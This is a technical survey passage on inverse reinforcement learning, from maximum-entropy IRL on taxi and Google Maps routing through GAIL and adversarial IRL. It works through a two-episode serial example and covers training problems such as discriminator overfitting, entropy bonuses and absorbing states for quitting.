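The 2008 method was designed for road networks, where each turn leads to a known road, so the bias does not arise. Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. Their model had over 300,000 road segments as states and described routes by 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. The researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403, given each trip's origin and destination.

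On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route actually driven, and the overlap was at least 90 per cent for 53.0 per cent of trips. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent and 43.1 per cent on the same measures, so the learned preferences made a useful but moderate improvement. The 78.8 per cent figure measures shared distance, although Rawat and Rust summarise it as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly.

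*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a later review by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reports an extended model that included time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. It reached 82.6 per cent shared distance, with high overlap on 61.0 per cent of trips. The review compares it with models that predict the next turn from the destination and recent road segments, much like a behavioural clone. The best of those reached 62.5 and 30.1 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the extra traffic information, but the fastest-route rule also beat the next-turn models by about ten points of shared distance, so assuming that drivers seek efficient routes evidently improved prediction a lot.

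The review also applied the approach to a day of activities for 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Encoding a day took 118.3 bits with the maximum-entropy model, 3.5 per cent fewer than the 122.6 bits with a simple Markov model. The maximum-entropy model also used the time of day and each person's age and gender, so this preliminary comparison does not isolate the benefit of modelling people as planners.

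### Reducing the costs

*A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) lists what the basic algorithm needs: records of behaviour, a feature list for every state and action, and a full specification of the decision process, including the transition probabilities but not the reward. For a ship sailing to port on a grid, the analyst has to know where each heading takes it from every square. Later estimators avoid much of the repeated planning that the basic algorithm's updates require.

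Neural networks reduced the work of choosing features. The analyst replaces $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ with a network $r_\theta(s,a)$ that takes a fuller description of the state, and the update uses the gradient of the network's output in place of the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

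The likelihood interpretation still holds, but Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from matching feature totals no longer applies. The objective is also no longer guaranteed to be convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution.

Planning was the larger obstacle for robots, whose states are continuous and whose movements are hard to model. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, avoided an exact solution by estimating $Z$ from samples. If a policy generates $M$ paths with probabilities $q(\tau_j)$, then

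$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\{r_\theta(\tau_j)\}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $r_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along a path. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the policy generates some paths more often than others. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely generates the paths with the highest rewards. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy a little under that reward, so that the samples move towards the paths that matter most for $Z$. The policy never has to be optimal for the current reward.

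This removes the need for a written transition model, but the policy still needs an environment to act in. Finn and colleagues ran theirs on a physical robot. An analyst with an archive of human choices needs a simulator, or some other way to find out what would have happened after an action nobody took. The sampling formula also uses the path version of the model, so it has the same bias when transitions are random.

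The robot learned to place a plate in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, each from 25 to 30 human demonstrations. It placed the plate successfully every time, while an earlier sampling method always failed. In the pouring task, the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts at new cup positions, but a new policy trained from the learned reward alone succeeded in only 34 per cent. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they recommended keeping the policy for such skills and discarding the reward. That is good advice for operating a robot, but it does not help someone who wants the reward itself.

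### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes what Rawat and Rust call the largest published real-world application of IRL. The model had 200 million states and up to 360 million reward parameters. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

A practical reason to learn a reward at this scale was that the same reward works for every destination. It needs one number for each turn from each road segment, and an ordinary route-finding program can use those numbers for any trip. A table of choice probabilities would need a separate set for every destination, which would multiply its size by the number of segments.

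The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also reduced the computation needed for planning by using the soft Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps and then assuming that the driver follows the single best route to the destination. With ten soft steps, the method produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the full maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many routes nearby and only a rough continuation beyond them, but the accuracy differences were too small to establish this.

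Another problem with the full method was that route finding had no discounting, so a driver in the model could circle indefinitely before arriving. If every segment offers two onward choices with reward $r$, each extra step doubles the number of paths and multiplies each one's weight by $e^r$. The sum of the path weights, $Z$, is finite only if $2e^r<1$, or $r<-0.693$. Training became unstable when rewards came too close to zero, so the researchers had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully.

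The main reported result is a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality at a global scale. Route quality here means the share of test trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the one driven. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 per cent, under a travel-time rule with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, to 49.6 per cent. That is a relative gain of about 16 per cent, but less than seven percentage points. The 24 per cent figure is for two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in nine metropolitan areas. The gain over other IRL methods was also small. In the same nine areas, the new method matched 50.3 per cent of car trips, compared with 50.1 per cent for a maximum-entropy method with the same kind of reward.

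The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes probably reflect its suggestions as well as their own preferences. The learned reward also contains more than preferences. Most of its parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, and in the nine areas these adjustments accounted for about half of the improvement for cars over the hand-tuned rule. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which offset the error.

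## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produces a policy and a reward

Maximum-entropy IRL compares people with a model through totals, such as how much of each feature they collect, whereas adversarial methods use a classifier. The analyst simulates people with the current policy, mixes the simulated transitions with the real ones, and trains the classifier to estimate the probability that a given transition is real. Computer scientists call the classifier the discriminator and the policy the generator, terms taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use the same pairing to produce realistic images.

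### What the classifier measures

Suppose a transition $x$ occurs $p(x)$ times in the real records and $q(x)$ times in a simulated set of the same size. The usual training objective is the total log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels, and $x$ contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log\{1-D(x)\},$$

where $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is real. The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero at

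$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The best classifier's log-odds are therefore the log of a density ratio, which is how many times more common the transition is among real people than in the simulation. The analyst gets this ratio without modelling either distribution.

For example, take the 10,000 real readers of the two-episode serial and simulate 10,000 more who toss a coin at each episode.

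| Transition | Real | Simulated | Best $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read episode 1 | 6,642 | 5,000 | 0.571 |
| Leave at episode 1 | 3,358 | 5,000 | 0.402 |
| Read episode 2 | 4,856 | 2,500 | 0.660 |
| Leave at episode 2 | 1,786 | 2,500 | 0.417 |

The ratio depends on how often people reach a state as well as on what they do there. At episode 2, 27 per cent of real readers leave, compared with 50 per cent of simulated ones. Those percentages alone would give $D=0.35$, but $D$ is 0.417 because more real readers than simulated ones reach that episode.

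### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used such a classifier to train a policy. They started from maximum-entropy IRL with a separate reward for every action in every state. The totals the model must match are then the occupancies themselves, and only one policy can produce a given set of occupancies. At episode 2, for instance, occupancies of 0.437 for reading and 0.161 for leaving imply a reading probability of 0.437/(0.437 + 0.161) = 0.731. An analyst who wants only the policy can therefore match occupancies directly, without estimating a reward.

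In a large problem, most combinations of state and action never occur in a finite set of records, and an exact match would stop the policy from ever visiting them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the exact match with a penalty for being different, which the classifier measures:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_\pi[\log\{1-D(s,a)\}]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

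$H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ its weight. Ho and Ermon define $D$ as the probability that a transition is simulated, but the formula here reverses this to match AIRL. With the best classifier, the first two terms equal $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of occupancies, each scaled to sum to one. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

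Maximum-entropy IRL searches over rewards in an outer loop and solves a planning problem for each candidate. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that when the reward can be any function, the analyst can swap the order and search over policies in the outer loop. GAIL then alternates small updates to the classifier and the policy without solving a full planning problem in between, which explains much of its practical appeal.

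Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving an arm to a target. GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as training a policy on the true reward does.

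GAIL imitates people well but does not give the analyst a reward. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one task, and a perfect policy then has the same occupancies as the people it imitates. The best classifier therefore returns $D=1/2$ for every transition, so any reward calculated from it is the same for every action. At episode 2 of the serial, a noisy planner with this reward would read half the time, whereas 73 per cent of people read.

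Stopping training earlier does not help, because the log-odds then compare people with the policy at that point. In the first table, reading episode 2 looks attractive partly because the simulated readers choose at random. Kang adds that an analyst cannot avoid this problem by fitting a value function separately and deriving a reward from it. Matching occupancies constrains only a weighted average of the errors in the Bellman equation, so a large positive error in one state can cancel a large negative error in another.

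### Adversarial networks as maximum-entropy IRL

The analyst knows the probabilities that the policy assigns, however, so the classifier does not have to learn them. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, put these known probabilities into a discriminator for whole histories. Written with rewards instead of costs, it is

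$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z\exp\{r_\theta(\tau)\}}{\frac1Z\exp\{r_\theta(\tau)\}+q(\tau)},$$

where $r_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along history $\tau$, $q(\tau)$ is the policy's probability of producing it, and $Z$ is a constant that the analyst also estimates. This has the same form as $p/(p+q)$. The best discriminator therefore has $\exp\{r_\theta(\tau)\}/Z$ equal to the real density $p(\tau)$, whatever the policy is. That expression is the path model from maximum-entropy IRL, and so the classifier now contains a reward.

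Finn and colleagues proved that training this GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning, which estimates $Z$ from sampled paths. Their proof has three parts. First, the value of $Z$ that gives the best classification satisfies

$$Z=\mathbb E_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp\{r_\theta(\tau)\}}{\frac{1}{2Z}\exp\{r_\theta(\tau)\}+\frac12 q(\tau)}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is an even mixture of real and simulated histories. This is the sampling estimate with real histories added, which protects it when the policy rarely produces the paths with high rewards. Next, with this $Z$ and the sampling weights held fixed, the classifier's gradient with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. Finally, the classifier's log-odds are

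$$\log D_\theta(\tau)-\log\{1-D_\theta(\tau)\}=r_\theta(\tau)-\log q(\tau)-\log Z.$$

If the analyst trains the policy to maximise the average of this quantity, the policy maximises reward plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

An analyst who can calculate the policy's probabilities could also maximise the likelihood directly, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training is better when the policy is too simple to represent everything people do. A policy fitted by likelihood has to give some probability to every observed behaviour, so it can also give probability to behaviours in between that nobody shows. An adversarially trained policy tends to reproduce some of the common behaviours well and miss others. This suits a robot that needs one good way to pour a drink better than it suits a model of a population, where the analyst usually wants the uncommon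 behaviours too.

### Why whole histories were too noisy

Finn and colleagues did not test their discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested it on four tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. It worked on the simplest task, swinging up a pendulum, and failed on the other three. On a simulated swimming task, the policy trained with it scored −10.6, compared with −11.5 for random actions, 139.1 for AIRL and 141.1 for the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies whole histories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal.

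A long history makes the classification too easy. Suppose a day consists of 96 decisions and the real choice is 10 per cent more likely, on average, under people's behaviour than under the policy. The odds that the whole day is real are then about $1.1^{96}$, or 9,400 to 1. The classifier can label almost every history with near certainty, but its single output for the day doesn't show which of the 96 choices were unrealistic. It also has only one training example per person, instead of 96.

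### The AIRL discriminator

AIRL classifies single transitions. In the log-odds of a whole history, the transition probabilities cancel because real and simulated people face the same environment. What remains, apart from a constant, is a sum with one term per step: a score $f$ for the transition minus the log-probability of the action under the policy. AIRL uses one such term as the log-odds for one transition. Solving for $D$, with $f$ short for $f(s,a,s')$, gives

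$$D=\frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

An action may appear in a simulated transition simply because the current policy takes it often, so the denominator includes the policy's probability. The classifier can then compare how typical the action is of people, which the score measures, with how typical it is of the policy.

Kang points out that this step is a choice of method and does not follow from the formula for whole histories. The best classifier of single transitions would also use how often real and simulated people reach each state. During training, $f$ absorbs this difference. If $f$ can take any form, the best classifier sets it to

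$$f(s,a)=\log\pi^*(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d^*(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is people's actual policy and $d^*(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are how often real and simulated people visit the state. The second term disappears once the policy behaves as people do.

That leaves $f=\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, the log-probability reward. It reproduces the original choices perfectly, but it predicted no response at all when the publisher cancelled the serial half the time. Fu and colleagues therefore gave $f$ a structure:

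$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the candidate for the reward. The function $h$ is a shaping potential, a number for each state whose discounted change the formula adds to the reward. Adding such a term leaves the policy unchanged, because the changes cancel along a history:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\{\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\}=\gamma^T h(s_T)-h(s_0).$$

Nobody can alter their starting state, so $h(s_0)$ does not affect any choice. If the process can end, the analyst has to set $h$ to zero in the final state. Otherwise $\gamma^T h(s_T)$ would reward or penalise people for finishing early.

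### The signal that trains the policy

The analyst rewards the policy for transitions that the classifier takes for real. AIRL measures this by the log-odds, $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Both $D$ and $1-D$ have the denominator $\exp(f)+\pi$, which cancels:

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log\frac{\exp\{f(s,a,s')\}}{\pi(a\mid s)}=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The background section of Fu and colleagues' paper gives the corresponding formula for whole histories with the opposite sign, but their algorithm uses the sign shown here.

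The average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own choices is its entropy. The expected discounted total of the signal is therefore

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]+H(\pi),$$

which is the noisy planner's objective with $\sigma=1$ and $f$ as the reward. Improving the policy on this signal amounts to solving the soft Bellman equation gradually. Because the policy controls only actions, this step uses the causal version of maximum-entropy planning, although the argument for the discriminator began with the path version.

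When the policy matches people and the classifier can represent the best answer, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But in AIRL, $D=1/2$ means that $\exp(f)=\pi$, and therefore

$$f(s,a,s')=\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The score $f$ equals the soft advantage. The training signal is now zero for every transition, but $f$ still differs between actions because the analyst kept the policy's probability separate from $f$.

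In the serial, setting $g$ to the true reward and $h$ to the true values gives exactly these scores. The true values are $h(1)=1.091$, $h(2)=1.313$ and zero at the end.

| Transition | $g+0.9\,h(s')-h(s)$ | $f$ | $\exp(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read episode 1 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.313 − 1.091 | −0.409 | 0.664 |
| Leave at episode 1 | 0 + 0 − 1.091 | −1.091 | 0.336 |
| Read episode 2 | 1 + 0 − 1.313 | −0.313 | 0.731 |
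| Leave at episode 2 | 0 + 0 − 1.313 | −1.313 | 0.269 |

The last column contains the readers' choice probabilities. Setting $h$ to zero and $g$ to the log-probabilities would give the same four scores, so the classifier cannot distinguish the two solutions. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant only under further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

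Random transitions complicate the result because $f$ depends on the next state and the soft advantage does not. Suppose again that the publisher cancels the serial half the time after episode 1 and readers know it. The value of episode 1 falls to 0.740. With the true reward and values, $f$ for reading episode 1 is −0.058 if episode 2 appears and −1.240 if it does not. The average is −0.649, the log of the true reading probability of 0.523. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The estimate is correct on average, but $D$ is 0.64 if episode 2 appears and 0.36 if it does not, instead of 1/2 in both cases. Kang notes that when $g$ depends only on the state, there may be no choice of $g$ and $h$ that makes $D$ equal 1/2 everywhere.

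### The networks for human data

Records of human choices mostly consist of categories, unlike the continuous positions and speeds of robots. In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted AIRL to a household travel survey from Singapore. They divided each person's day into 96 intervals of 15 minutes. In each interval, the person is at home, at work, at school, somewhere else or travelling, and the action is what to do in the next interval.

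The state has five parts: the time of day, the current activity, how long it has lasted, the number of activities so far, and the time since the person last left home. Liang and colleagues treat all five as categories. For each category, the network learns an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents it. The network also learns embeddings for categorical personal attributes, such as type of employment, but takes age and income as numbers between 0 and 1.

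| Function | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | state, personal attributes | a probability for each feasible action |
| Reward $g$ | state, action, personal attributes | one number, the immediate reward |
| Potential $h$ | state, personal attributes | one number, which plays the role of a value |

Each function is a separate three-layer network. The analyst evaluates $h$ at both the current and the next state, then calculates $D$ from the three networks' outputs, so the discriminator has no network of its own. Including personal attributes lets two people in the same situation have different rewards and choice probabilities.

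Some actions are impossible in some states. For example, a person at work can stay there or start to travel, but cannot be at home in the next interval without a journey. Liang and colleagues use a mask to remove infeasible actions before the softmax step, so those actions get a probability of exactly zero and the probabilities of the others sum to one. Infeasible actions then appear in neither the real nor the simulated transitions. The data therefore contain no direct information about $g$ for these actions, and the analyst should not interpret those values.

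The simulation also needs a transition rule. In the travel survey, this rule is known and deterministic. At each step, the clock advances 15 minutes, and the duration of an activity either grows by one interval or resets. In a study of readers, the analyst would need to know or estimate which episode each reader could see next.

### The algorithm

The whole procedure, in the form an analyst would use for choice records, is as follows.

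1. Convert each person's record into transitions $(s,a,s')$, and mark the final state if the process can end.
2. Choose starting values for the policy $\pi$, the reward $g$ and the potential $h$.
3. Draw starting states and personal attributes from the data, and simulate histories with the current policy and the transition rule.
4. Take equal numbers of real and simulated transitions. For each one, calculate $f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, the policy's log-probability of the action, and $D$.
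5. Hold the policy fixed and update $g$ and $h$ to increase $\log D$ on the real transitions and $\log(1-D)$ on the simulated ones. This is logistic regression with log-odds $f-\log\pi$.
6. Hold $g$ and $h$ fixed and calculate the signal $f-\log\pi$ for each simulated transition.
7. Update the policy to increase the expected discounted total of this signal.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the policy and the scores settle, then keep $\pi$ as the model of behaviour and $g$ as the estimated reward.

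Step 7 can use any method for improving a policy. Liang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy. When there are few states and the transition rule is known, the analyst can instead solve the soft Bellman equation exactly. econirl's *AIRL*, a page from the documentation of a software package for discrete choice, describes a version that does this. It plans with $g$ alone by default but can plan with $f$ instead. With exact planning, both give the same policy because the potential does not affect it.

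imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the manual for a widely available implementation, adds two warnings. The demonstrator's choices must be random to some degree. If people never took an available action, the best $f$ for it would be the log of zero, and training would push the score down without limit. Human choices usually meet this requirement, though rare actions can still cause difficulty.

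The other warning concerns histories of different lengths, because where a history ends can reveal information about the reward. By default, the imitation library does not train on such histories. In a study of reading, the main thing to explain is when people stop, so the analyst has to include stopping as an action and treat the end as a state.

In an idealised run on the serial, the policy starts with coin tosses, the samples are very large, and each round finds the best classifier and then the best policy for the resulting $f$. The scores for episode 1 are correct from the first round, because every reader starts there.

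| Round | Simulated reading rates | $f$ at episode 2: read, leave | Updated reading rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | −0.029, −1.029 | 0.719, 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.719, 0.731 | −0.392, −1.392 | 0.648, 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.648, 0.731 | −0.289, −1.289 | 0.669, 0.731 |
| Limit | 0.664, 0.731 | −0.313, −1.313 | 0.664, 0.731 |

In round 1, too few simulated readers reach episode 2, so the classifier treats reaching it as a sign of a real reader. Both scores at episode 2 are 0.284 too high. Their difference is already correct, so the updated policy reads episode 2 at the right rate. But the extra 0.284 makes episode 2 look more valuable from episode 1, and the policy at episode 1 overshoots to 0.719. Too many simulated readers now reach episode 2, the classifier lowers both scores there, and the policy at episode 1 falls back to 0.648. Each round reverses the error at episode 1 and reduces it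 to about 30 per cent of its previous size.

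## What happens during training

In the idealised run on the serial, the error at episode 1 changes sign each round and shrinks to about 30 per cent of its previous size, so the policy soon settles. Actual training runs are often less orderly. The reward that trains the policy keeps changing because, until the simulation matches people, the score $f$ depends on both how likely people are to take an action and how often the simulation reaches the state compared with them. Only the first is related to preferences.

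### A reward that depends on the current policy

Let $p$ be the share of simulated readers who read episode 1, and $p^*=0.664$ the real share. With the best classifier, both scores at episode 2 are too high by $\log(p^*/p)$, which is 0.284 in the first round. This is also the value that the planner gives to reaching episode 2. A planner at episode 1 adds the discounted value to the log-odds of reading, so the next policy $p'$ satisfies

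$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}+\gamma\log\frac{p^*}{p}.$$

If $p$ is slightly too low, $p'$ is too high. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error by $-\gamma(1-p^*)=-0.9\times0.336=-0.30$. This calculation uses equal numbers of real and simulated readers. With equal numbers of transitions, $p$ first overshoots to 0.699 instead of 0.719, and the limit is the same.

Stopping training early gives the wrong reward as well as the wrong policy. With the reward for leaving fixed at zero, the policies from the first three rounds imply rewards of −0.24, −0.57 and −0.48 for reading episode 1, compared with a true reward of −0.5.

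Fu and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call forgetting. Late in training, the classifier only has to separate people from a policy that already behaves like them. The reward can then lose the signal that steered earlier policies away from bad choices, and a new policy trained from scratch on this reward may make those choices again. To reduce forgetting, they trained the classifier on simulated transitions from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

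### Why long records can make training unstable

The two-episode serial converges easily because only one error matters. In a longer serial, an error at one episode changes how many simulated readers reach every later episode. The classifier corrects the scores at all those episodes, and the planner carries the corrections back to the first episode, where they add up.

In one example, 95 per cent of a serial's readers continue at each episode, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Linearising the exact updates around the solution shows that small errors die out with nine episodes but grow with ten. With 50 episodes, the largest error component grows about 5.5-fold and changes sign each round. Training therefore fails to settle even though the classifier and the planner are both perfect.

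Smaller policy steps solve this. If the log-odds of each choice move only a quarter of the way to the new plan, errors shrink in the 50-episode serial too. The limit on each update in proximal policy optimisation (PPO) helps in the same way. Pooling simulated readers from several rounds also works, because the classifier then responds to an average of recent policies. In the linearised calculation, pooling the last six rounds is enough.

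The discriminator divides by the policy's choice probability. When the analyst pools simulated readers from different rounds, this should be the average probability over the pooled readers. Suppose half the simulated readers come from the first round and half from the second, so that 60.9 per cent of them read episode 1. If the analyst uses the current policy's 71.9 per cent instead, the best scores for reading and leaving differ by 1.18 rather than the correct 0.68.

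This may explain a result from the largest experiment on adversarial imitation. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks to compare over 50 design choices. Including the policy's log-probability in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly reduced performance. The drop occurred mainly in runs with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Including the shaping potential made little difference. But Orsini and colleagues measured only the policies' performance, and they note that AIRL includes both terms to recover a reward.

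### A classifier that separates too well

In practice, the classifier is trained on data from a limited number of real people and can memorise them. With only ten real readers, there is a 14 per cent chance that none of them leaves at episode 2. If none does, the best unrestricted score for leaving there is minus infinity, and the policy learns never to leave at that point. Detailed states make this more likely, because many combinations of state and action occur once or never in the records.

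Memorisation also weakens the training signal. If the classifier confidently rejects every simulated transition, the policy gets a large penalty whatever it does, and the differences between penalties may reflect accidents of the sample. There are several standard ways to restrain the classifier:

- a gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change steeply with the inputs;
- spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between inputs;
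- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero.

Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation worked best overall, with the other three only slightly worse. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it mattered more for a walking humanoid and a robot hand. A very low learning rate for the classifier partly replaced explicit regularisation. Without explicit regularisation, the best rate was $10^{-6}$, at least 100 times lower than the best rates for the policy.

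On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, the classifiers that worked best tended to be smaller and have lower learning rates than those that worked best with demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor guide to how these methods perform on human data, although two tasks are too few to establish which settings work best for human data in general.

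AIRL's training signal, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, worked best with artificial demonstrations, but $-\log(1-D)$ worked better in the two tasks with human demonstrations. With a perfect classifier and no entropy bonus, AIRL's signal minimises the KL divergence from the policy's occupancies to people's. That divergence is unbounded, and it penalises a policy much more for doing things people never do than for missing some of the things they do. The alternative signal minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this helps when an exact match is impossible. In their tasks, the human demonstrators could stop when they had finished, but the simulated hand always had to continue for 200 steps. Including stopping as an action removes that particular mismatch.

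Because the classifier in AIRL contains the reward, smoothing the classifier's output can also flatten the estimated preferences, even when it improves imitation. For example, suppose an analyst enters genres as indicator variables, each 0 or 1, and applies spectral normalisation with a limit of 1 to every layer of the reward network. With the usual activation functions, the rewards for two genres can then differ by at most 1.41, however strongly readers prefer one of them.

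### How many policy steps to take

The classifier can also get ahead of the policy if the policy changes too slowly. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues show that the classifier's gradient matches that of maximum-entropy IRL when the policy is optimal for the current score. Otherwise, the update compares people's behavior with that of a policy that has not yet adapted to the latest change in reward.

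Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore updated the policy several times after each classifier update. Their version imitated four simulated robots better than standard AIRL did, but it also replaced PPO with SAC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra policy updates. Orsini and colleagues instead doubled the number of classifier updates and found a slight improvement on the robot-hand tasks. The best ratio of policy to classifier updates evidently depends on the task and on how fast each network learns. The long serial also shows that fully optimizing the policy in each round can be too much.

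### Keeping the right amount of randomness

AIRL's training signal, $f-\log\pi$, already contains an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Many algorithms for improving a policy add a second entropy bonus to encourage exploration. If its weight is $\alpha$, the policy behaves like a planner with noise scale $1+\alpha$.

At episode 2 of the serial, the best scores for reading and leaving differ by 1, which should produce a reading rate of 73.1 per cent. An extra bonus with a weight of 0.1 lowers the rate to 71.3 per cent, and a weight of 1 to 62.2 per cent. More training does not remove this error. An analyst who wants realistic choice probabilities should therefore reduce any extra bonus to zero by the end of training.

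Too little randomness is also harmful. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state cannot reproduce a 73–27 choice, and it provides no further evidence about the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tried AIRL on a simple maze with TD3, which trains a deterministic policy. Results varied widely across ten runs that differed only in their random starting values and samples. They attribute this to the small overlap between what the untrained policy does and what the demonstrator does. Where the two do not overlap, the classifier separates them perfectly, and its output gives almost no indication of how to improve the policy.

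### When people can quit

When people can choose to stop, for example by leaving a serial or cancelling a subscription, the sign of the training signal matters because a longer history accumulates more of it. Suppose that the policy already matches people and $D=1/2$ everywhere. The table shows the reward for each choice at episode 1 under three common signals, given that reading leads to one more transition.

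| Signal | Per transition | Total after leaving | Total after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.317 |
| $\log D$ | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.317 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first signal rewards people for staying, whatever they do, and the second rewards them for leaving. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) fixed $D$ at 1/2 and trained a simulated hopping robot on $-\log(1-D)$ alone, without demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, because it got a reward for every step on which it did not fall. The same signal failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, in a task that required a robot arm to reach a block quickly.

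AIRL's signal usually has such a bias at the start of training, though not at equilibrium. The discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy, so most of the policy's transitions get negative signals, and the agent can stop these penalties by ending the history. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents often learned to finish early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

The same can happen later if the classifier memorises the real readers. Suppose the policy matches the real readers, but the classifier gives every simulated transition a 10 per cent chance of being real. The signal is then $\log(0.1/0.9)=-2.20$ per transition. Reading episode 1 leads to a second penalty, worth −1.98 after discounting, so the policy's best response is to read it only 21 per cent of the time. Real readers read it 66 per cent of the time, so an analyst could easily mistake the policy's lower rate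 for a strong dislike of the serial.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the end as a state in which time continues to pass. After the last action $a_T$, the history moves to an absorbing state $s_{\text{end}}$, which it never leaves. The classifier compares real and simulated transitions there too, and the total signal from the last action onwards becomes

$$r_T+\gamma\,r_{\text{end}}+\gamma^2\,r_{\text{end}}+\cdots$$

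Here $r_T$ is the training signal for the last action, and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the signal for each step after the end. Earlier methods implicitly set $r_{\text{end}}$ to zero. If the classifier penalises every simulated transition equally, someone who leaves now collects the same penalties as someone who stays, so the bias cancels. An extra input that marks the absorbing state is enough to implement this. The terms after the first add up to $\gamma r_{\text{end}}/(1-\gamma)$, but training was much less stable when the researchers used that formula directly.

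Orsini and colleagues confirmed that this correction matters. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ performed much better than the other signals in tasks where good behaviour produces long histories. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of the apparent imitation had come from the reward for surviving.

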